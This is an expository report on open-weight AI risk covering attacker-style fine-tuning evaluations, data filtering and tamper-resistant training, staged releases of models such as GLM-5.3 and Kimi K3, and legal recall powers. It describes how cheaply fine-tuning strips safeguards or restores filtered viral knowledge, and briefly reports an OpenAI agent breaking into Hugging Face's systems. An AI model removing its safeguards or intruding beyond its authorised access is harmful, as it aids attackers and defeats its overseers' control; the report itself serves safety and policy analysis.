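On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, but on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

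The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model scored below o3 on every test and completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching code for flaws in private, but would be conspicuous on a live system.

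OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either area, even after this fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison with o3 left little room for error in biology. In July 2025, the month before gpt-oss's release, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. The tests could also have underestimated the danger, because the researchers had limited training data, used simple tools and did not retrain the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But they did not fine-tune the rival open models either, so gpt-oss's lead over them may have been smaller than it looked.

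### Choosing the attacker to test against

The unmodified gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. A developer that tested only the version it planned to publish would not have found out how much the model knew.

The test should assume a capable group even if few such groups exist, because once one group removes a safeguard, it can publish the modified weights, and everyone else only needs to download them.

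Attackers also have years to improve while the published weights stay the same. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes data filtering as slowing or deterring people rather than blocking them, and discusses how AI models can help remove such safeguards. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that as AI agents take over the engineering, the main remaining barrier will be the cost of the attack. A 2025 test that assumed an unaided amateur would therefore be weak evidence of what an amateur could do in 2027.

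But "capable" needs a definition, because a group with enough money could train its own model and would not need the published one. OpenAI set its limit on the attacker's resources just below that point. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers describe the attacker in writing before testing, including their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise, a developer could choose an attacker weak enough for the model to pass the test. Doctors register the plan of a clinical trial in advance for a similar reason.

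Few developers have published tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release as an attacker would.

### Genome and protein models

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design new molecules, and developers usually publish the weights. One such model, Evo 2, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, out of its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened the model's performance on human viruses.

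Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion. They fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next letter of a sequence.

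Perplexity on 12 human viruses left out of the fine-tuning fell from 3.83 to 3.55 in the model fine-tuned on human viruses and to 3.73 in the control, but the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. The gap between them was clearer when they predicted which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 evade immunity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original model and the control did no better than guessing, while the model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, although it had not been trained on that virus. But an existing specialised tool scored 0.8, so an attacker interested in this task would have had no reason to use Evo 2.

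*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that recovery depended on how closely the viruses were related. Fine-tuning on some species quickly improved predictions for another species in the same genus. Predictions for a different genus improved much less in one experiment and not significantly in another.

Wei and colleagues also found signs that the knowledge was partly present before any fine-tuning. A simple statistical model fitted to Evo 2's internal numbers predicted the effects of mutations with a correlation of 0.159 with laboratory measurements, about as good as a protein model trained without a filter. This correlation is weak, and an ordinary text model that had never been trained on DNA sequences reached about 0.10 by the same method. Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2's abilities are still too limited to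 exploit readily.

Neither team had an unfiltered version of Evo 2, so neither could say how much ability the exclusion had removed. To measure the effect of such filtering, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins while barely affecting other proteins. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins gained 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

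The protection varied between virus families, which an average across all viruses would have hidden. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences. Predictions of mutations in the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

The exclusion was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for less than $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but most of the relevant sequences are already public. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the attacker might have to pay far more for data than for computing. Leaving material out of a model's training data is a better safeguard when other people cannot easily get that material. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or the models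 as well.

Black and colleagues point out that such exclusions also make a model less useful for designing vaccines, particularly in a pandemic, because it knows little about viruses.

### Training a model to resist changes

In tamper-resistant training, a developer takes a model that may already have dangerous abilities and tries to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. A common approach is to simulate an attack and train the model to behave safely even after the attack has changed its weights.

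These defences were weaker than early results suggested. Their designers often reported that they had survived training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Defences that lasted longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge or fluency. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR, a well-known method, partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted attacks poorly and damaged the model.

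A defence can also fail because its designers prepared for the wrong attack. TAR and a newer method, SEAM, are designed for attackers who fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also tested such defences against attacks that involve no further training, which earlier evaluations had left out.

One of the stronger results of 2026 comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduces a method called PATCHER. Earlier methods simulated short attacks because they had to compute a new one for every step of defensive training. PATCHER simulates a long attack, records the total change in the weights, δ, and reuses it for many steps. At each step, the model learns to minimise:

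α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

Here θ is the current weights, L is the model's error when it should be giving safe answers, and α sets how much the attacked version counts compared with the normal one. The resulting model should stay safe even if an attacker moves its weights by about δ.

The researchers then fine-tuned protected models on three harmful datasets. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers on one of the tests.

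| Defence | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did much better than the other methods on the first two datasets. On the third, the model still gave harmful answers 71.4% of the time, only slightly less often than with ordinary safety training. An attacker can try several datasets and keep the one that works best, so a method's worst result matters more than its average. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on all three.

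PATCHER's main experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion weights. They also measured compliance with harmful requests rather than dangerous knowledge, so the figures cannot be compared directly with those for filtering or for the improved unlearning methods of 2026.

Results in this research are difficult to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests, applied to 21 models with nine kinds of attack. A developer choosing a defence can at least use these tests to check it against attacks that its designers did not pick.

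### What a filter can separate

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and seems to work poorly on general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a bad request, and that it may need some examples of harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it.

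Narrow topics within a field are also hard to filter out, because a model can infer some of the missing knowledge from related material. Casper and colleagues suggest that removing a whole area of science or engineering gives more durable protection than removing a niche within it, but a wider filter removes more useful knowledge.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reduces this loss by hiding individual words or phrases from the model instead of discarding whole documents. A mostly ordinary medical paper can then stay in the training set without its few hazardous passages. But the classifier selects words by subject, such as virology, and can't identify which passages would make a model more dangerous.

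Another approach is to store hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the model during training, so the developer can remove it before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this produces two models from one training run. The developer could publish the reduced version and offer the complete one to trusted users on its own servers. The developer still has to decide what counts as hazardous before training begins.

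That decision is especially hard in cybersecurity, where filtering, like unlearning, would also remove knowledge that defenders need. Casper and colleagues list filtering out harmful abilities that are closely connected to useful ones as an unsolved problem.

When gpt-oss failed at hacking exercises in OpenAI's tests, it was usually because it managed its time poorly, made mistakes in using software tools, or gave up too early on a promising approach. Developers try to correct the same faults to make models better at ordinary programming. As they succeed, the models will probably become better at hacking too, even if developers add no documents about hacking to the training data.

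## Observed releases in stages

A developer cannot tell from laboratory tests how people will use a model once they have it. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and tests between them, before taking any step that cannot be undone. The developer can release smaller versions of the model first, limit access to a short list of trusted users, or open a hosted service before making the weights public. The table lists four models whose developers used one of these methods, and GLM-5.2, whose weights came out without an earlier trial stage.

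| Model | First step | Later steps | Full weights public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Smallest of four sizes, 14 February 2019 | Two larger sizes, in May and August | 5 November 2019 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Selected defenders, 7 April 2026 | A similar model for general use, 9 June | Not published |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Open weights | None | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Hosted service, 16 July 2026 | None | 27 July 2026 |
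| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Selected partners, 14 August 2026 | Wider hosted access | 28 August 2026 |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the largest to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI had not then promised to publish the full model. In May it decided to publish progressively larger versions and share the biggest ones with selected researchers first. It released a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million on 20 August.

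OpenAI published its findings in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) on the day it released the full model. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions. The average scores, from the smallest version to the largest, were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the last increase in size raised credibility much less than the one before it. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies had found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought the detector was too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

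By publishing a small version first, a developer can learn what people do with weights on their own machines, which hosted access cannot show. But OpenAI could see little of this with GPT-2, because someone using it for spam had no reason to mention it in public. The small versions were also an imperfect guide to the large one, since people may start misusing a model only once its text becomes convincing.

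In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized model. Two days after OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published a full-sized model that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too* (2019), they argued that their work was not unique and that researchers needed such models to counter generated text. OpenAI held back its own full model for another 75 days, although anyone could already download a similar one. The other groups' restraint made little difference once one group had published, as Bostrom and colleagues' analysis of the unilateralist's curse predicts.

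### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview by keeping it off general sale and giving it to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, dates the announcement to 7 April. According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks without human help and the company expected many other models to gain the same ability.

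The participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. It is harder to say how many they would have found anyway. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Part of the total may therefore reflect how many skilled people were looking at once. A flaw also remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, so the total overstates the protection gained by that date.

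On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

The defenders in Glasswing thus had 63 days before Anthropic offered a similar model to everyone. Other people also had a powerful new tool during that time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had measured.

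Anthropic kept the weights, so it could have reversed either stage and could shut out the users who had guessed the restricted model's location.

### The June suspension and GLM-5.2

Within about a week of Fable 5's launch, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend both models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an order limiting the models to US citizens, after which Anthropic suspended Fable 5.

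Mythos 5 later became available again to a limited group of users. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 was still unavailable at that point, but its successor, Fable 5.2, was on general sale by November. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages.

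This is the clearest recent evidence that access to a hosted model can be withdrawn from everyone and then restored to some. People who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it because of a decision they had no part in. Axios quotes investors and executives who wanted fixed rules instead of case-by-case orders. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, warned that such restrictions would undermine America's position in the race with China.

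The order had no effect on models whose weights were already public, and their number soon grew. According to *Top Agentic Performance*, the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 one day after the restrictions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, dates the release of the open weights to 16 June. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives the same date for the creation of the model's Hugging Face page and notes that the model has a permissive MIT licence. Z.ai must have been preparing the model for months, so the order is very unlikely to have caused the release.

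CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after it became available for anyone to download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. Results on safeguards were mixed, as GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open models but would help people develop attacks.

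Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers also worried that GLM-5.2 had made advanced hacking tools much cheaper and easier to get. But the model helped defenders too. In July, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it did so because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests.

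### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model in between and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards taking control of a target. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models, tested with their safeguards switched off, reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

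The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one complete attack. A real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

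Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent any of this work. Moonshot nonetheless published the weights on 27 July, as planned. The results could support that decision, because Kimi K3 was far behind the best hosted models, or count against it, because Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model until then.

The hosted stage gave the testers access before the irreversible step. But because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They published within a week, leaving Moonshot four days to respond.

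### GLM-5.3

Z.ai went further with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. OpenAI had given a similar reason when it postponed gpt-oss in July 2025.

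Z.ai published its own test results with the announcement:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Exploiting known flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed in two hours (ExploitGym) | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 |
| Attack tasks completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

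The Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3* calls the model's cybersecurity ability emergent and says it "developed faster than we expected". Axios, however, reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, suggests that both descriptions could be accurate, because Z.ai set out to make the model better at finding flaws and its ability to exploit them rose more than the company had intended.

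GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had been public since June. All the improvement came from further training. Someone else with enough skill, computing power and suitable practice tasks could have trained GLM-5.2 in the same direction. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as published, and two months of work by Z.ai then more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench. OpenAI had allowed for such gains by fine-tuning gpt-oss before testing it.

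During the hold, Z.ai first gave access to a group of launch partners and planned to add more. It also began offering the model to subscribers on its own servers, with several layers of protection, including software that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. Verified users could apply for the most sensitive functions through a "trusted access" programme. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reacted on 17 August by warning that open models with such skills were likely to accelerate threats significantly.

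Z.ai justified publishing by saying that defenders outside the large companies needed the same tools, and that a few providers of closed models should not control advanced cyber-defence. It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

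That admission leaves it unclear what the trusted-access programme could achieve after August. If the published weights contained the sensitive functions, verification restricted access to them only on Z.ai's servers, and an unverified user could download the model instead. During the two-week hold on the main model's weights, Z.ai released those of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* does not report how good the smaller model was at hacking.

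The full weights followed on 28 August, as Z.ai had scheduled, and the partners' tests do not seem to have changed the plan. The extra safety training may have changed how the model treated ordinary users. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *More refusals than 5.2*, one user complained that the model now refused requests using the same language as Claude. This is a single anecdote, and in later tests the refusals did little to stop attackers.

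### Assessments after publication

Most outside assessments of these open models appeared after the weights were public:

| Assessment | Published | Relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, by UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.2, by CAISI | 17 July | 31 days after |
| GLM-5.3, by CAISI | 17 September | 20 days after |
| GLM-5.3, by Anthropic | 29 September | 32 days after |
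| GLM-5.3, by Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 63 days after |

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. It also put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the Japanese institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. Both findings broadly agree with the results Z.ai published in August.

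Anthropic's assessment was harsher. Fasano and colleagues say that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The researchers conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, but accept that defenders can use the model too.

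Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the restricted alternative, so it benefits if customers and governments regard open models as dangerous. Its figures also show a smaller gap between the two companies' models than Z.ai's did. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for its own model and 78.0% for Mythos 5. The tests were different, and Fasano and colleagues draw their main comparison with Mythos Preview, which is older than Mythos 5.

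The finding about safeguards has some independent support. The security firm Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in the firm's tests. The model completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

Z.ai does not appear to have replied publicly to CAISI or Anthropic. It did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's report, according to AsiaOne.

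Earlier testing might not have produced better safeguards. If Z.ai had seen Anthropic's results in mid-August, it could have trained the model to resist those particular techniques, but anyone with the weights could still have removed the refusals by fine-tuning. The results would have been more useful for deciding whether to publish the weights, or to publish a version with less cybersecurity training. By September, Z.ai could apply such changes only to its own servers and to future models.

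### How far open models lag

Defenders can prepare for an open model's release if a closed model reaches the same level first. Researchers estimate the time available by finding the closed model that performs about as well as an open one and counting the months between their releases.

AISI compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks covering particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

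Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a slightly longer lag as of October. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but that figure covers its general abilities.

| Estimate | Open models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
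| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Leading open models | 6 to 7 |

AISI's two estimates suggest that the lag has shrunk since 2025, but Epoch AI's later figure is a reason for some caution. The difference between four months and seven may come from the choice of tests as much as from changes in the models. Some reports in June said Chinese systems had already caught up in cybersecurity, but the longer government tests do not support this for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

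AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to maximize their performance. It also warns that its results do not predict how quickly open models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model may be more attractive to an attacker than its ability alone suggests, because it costs less to run. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

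### What defenders gained

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If the two models are roughly equivalent, as Anthropic's tests suggest, defenders had a little under five months before attackers could get such a model without its developer's supervision. This is within AISI's range. Z.ai's hold accounted for 14 of the 143 days, and nearly all the rest was the time it took an open developer to catch up.

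That time would have passed even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Anthropic's staging changed who could use the model in the meantime. For the first 63 days only selected organisations could use it, and from June the general public could use a similar model with safeguards, except while the government had suspended it. The gain for defenders therefore depends on how well Anthropic's restrictions and safeguards kept attackers out, which nobody outside the company can fully measure.

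How much protection this buys depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose defenders find a group of flaws on the first day, and half of the systems that are still vulnerable receive a fix in each period of 30 days, or in each period of 90 days. The share still vulnerable when attackers get an equivalent model would be:

| Head start | Half fixed every 30 days | Half fixed every 90 days |
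|---|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3's hosted stage) | 78% | 92% |
| 14 days (GLM-5.3's hold) | 72% | 90% |
| 4 months | 6% | 39% |
| 7 months | 1% | 19% |

With these illustrative rates, a two-week hold leaves most systems exposed. A lag of several months is far more useful, though it still leaves many exposed if their owners are slow to install fixes. The table also optimistically assumes that defenders find every flaw at once. In practice they keep finding flaws throughout the period, which leaves much less time to fix the later ones. Publishing a fix can also alert attackers to the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Chmura expected attacks on known but unrepaired flaws to increase in the months after Mythos Preview's announcement.

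A head start is also of limited use to defenders without access. A large software company in Glasswing could search its own code in April, but a volunteer maintaining a small open-source library might not get a comparable tool until Anthropic or someone else offered one. Z.ai's argument for open weights is strongest on this point. A longer restricted stage helps the selected organisations and everyone who uses their software, but it leaves other software unexamined for longer.

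A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments shift effort from guardrails and export bans to securing computer systems, on the assumption that everyone will eventually be able to run a Mythos-class model at home. AISI likewise urges organisations to use the time to improve their defences, but also thinks combining several safeguards could meaningfully reduce the risk from open models. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because restrictions can provide some of the time needed to improve computer security.

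### Stages without a control group

No developer has released the same model in two ways, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the stages. Comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 cannot isolate the effect of a hold. They share a developer and a base model, and only GLM-5.3 had a hold, but it was also much better at hacking. More misuse of GLM-5.3 could be due to its greater ability, and less misuse could mean that GLM-5.2 already met attackers' needs. GPT-2 also provides little evidence, because its main danger was misleading text and no serious harm followed that an earlier full release could have made worse.

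The sample is also small and skewed towards releases that went ahead. A company that tested a model privately and decided not to release it might never disclose it. Such cases would be the best evidence that staging can prevent a harmful release.

In the three staged releases that ended with public weights, the developer eventually published the full model. This may mean that the tests found nothing serious enough to stop it, that the tests were too short, or that the developer had already decided to publish. It is hard to tell which, because neither Moonshot nor Z.ai seems to have announced beforehand which results would lead it to cancel. Waiting is valuable only if what a developer learns could change its decision, and a company that has promised customers the weights on a particular date has a strong reason to publish them anyway.

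OpenAI's staged release took nearly nine months, Moonshot's took 11 days and Z.ai's took two weeks. All three companies ended by publishing their model's weights, which is irreversible. By 6 September, nine days after Z.ai did so, Hugging Face had counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 and listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

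## Laws and release policies that rely on recall

If a regulator had judged GLM-5.3 too dangerous in mid-September 2026, it could have told Z.ai to withdraw the model, but people had already downloaded it more than 400,000 times. Several laws nonetheless allow authorities or courts to order a withdrawal, a recall or the deletion of a model. They cover different parts of the job:

| Law | Stopping new copies | Destroying existing copies | Undoing effects on later products |
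|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider must restrict or withdraw the model | The provider must recall it | Covers a modified model only if its maker also counts as a provider |
| EU data protection law | A regulator can stop a company using the data | The company erases its own copies and tells other holders about the request | A regulator can order the erasure of a model |
| US Federal Trade Commission orders | The company must stop using the data | The company deletes its own copies | The company deletes models it built from the data |
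| Copyright law | A court can forbid further copying | A court can order the destruction of unlawful copies | Depends on whether the weights contain a copy |

Legal documents are good evidence of what authorities intend and whom they can punish. They do not record how many copies of a model exist, so a recall order does not establish that anyone has recalled the model.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

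The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build around models. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure meant to get a system returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. If the same definitions apply to models, a provider could arguably comply with a recall order by trying to get copies of a model returned or disabled, even if most of them survived.

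These terms come from product-safety law, where a manufacturer can offer a refund for a faulty kettle and expect many owners to send it back. But someone who returns a file can keep a copy. A provider could recall a hosted model within hours by switching off the servers that run it, but could only seek takedowns and publish a warning for an open-weight model.

The Commission also has limited power over people who modify a model. Tse and colleagues explain that a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest a threshold for such changes of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who does it and republishes the weights would usually fall below the threshold.

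The recall power can still affect what a provider does before release. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of €300 million if it cannot satisfy the Commission, so it has good reason to test the model properly first. The threat is weaker against a developer with no European business to lose. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also focuses on the period before release. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code acknowledges that misuse of open weights is hard to monitor, and encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

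### Erasure under data protection law

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. If the organisation has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to notify others processing the data of the person's request to erase links and copies. What counts as reasonable depends on the cost and the available technology.

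The organisation therefore has to pass on the request but does not have to ensure that others act on it. Dataset makers with no list of users, like the makers of DukeMTMC, could do little more than post a notice.

A model trained on personal data may contain some of that data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted an opinion on when such a model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside data protection law. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data from the weights or obtain it by prompting the model, using any means they are reasonably likely to try. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase that data. If that is not possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself,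 provided this is proportionate.

Open weights make the anonymity test harder to pass. The Board tells regulators to distinguish a model that only a company's employees can use from one that is available to an unknown number of people using unknown methods. A model could pass at release and fail two years later, when someone finds a better way to extract data. The developer could then retrain its own copy, but copies already downloaded would still contain the data.

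The opinion also gives some responsibility to organisations that deploy other developers' models. If a model contains personal data, they should check appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully. This rule can affect existing copies, because each organisation is responsible for its own use and can be fined for it. It is likely to work well on a bank or a hospital but has little effect on an anonymous hobbyist, and the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities.

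### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than most authorities with derivatives. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, after alleging that the company had misled those users. In 2022 it reached a similar settlement with the weight-loss company WW, whose app had collected children's data without proper parental consent, and WW also paid $1.5 million.

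These orders require the company to delete the whole model, which avoids the problem of removing particular data from trained weights, known as unlearning. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a July 2024 report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes the difficulty of unlearning as central to such cases. Deleting the model is also a much stronger deterrent than deleting the data alone, because a company that only had to delete the photographs could keep the product it had built from them.

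Orders to delete a model work only if the company still controls it. If Everalbum had published its weights in 2020, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using them after the company deleted its own copy in 2021. Nearly all the models that Peng and colleagues traced to MS-Celeb-1M stayed available after Microsoft withdrew the dataset.

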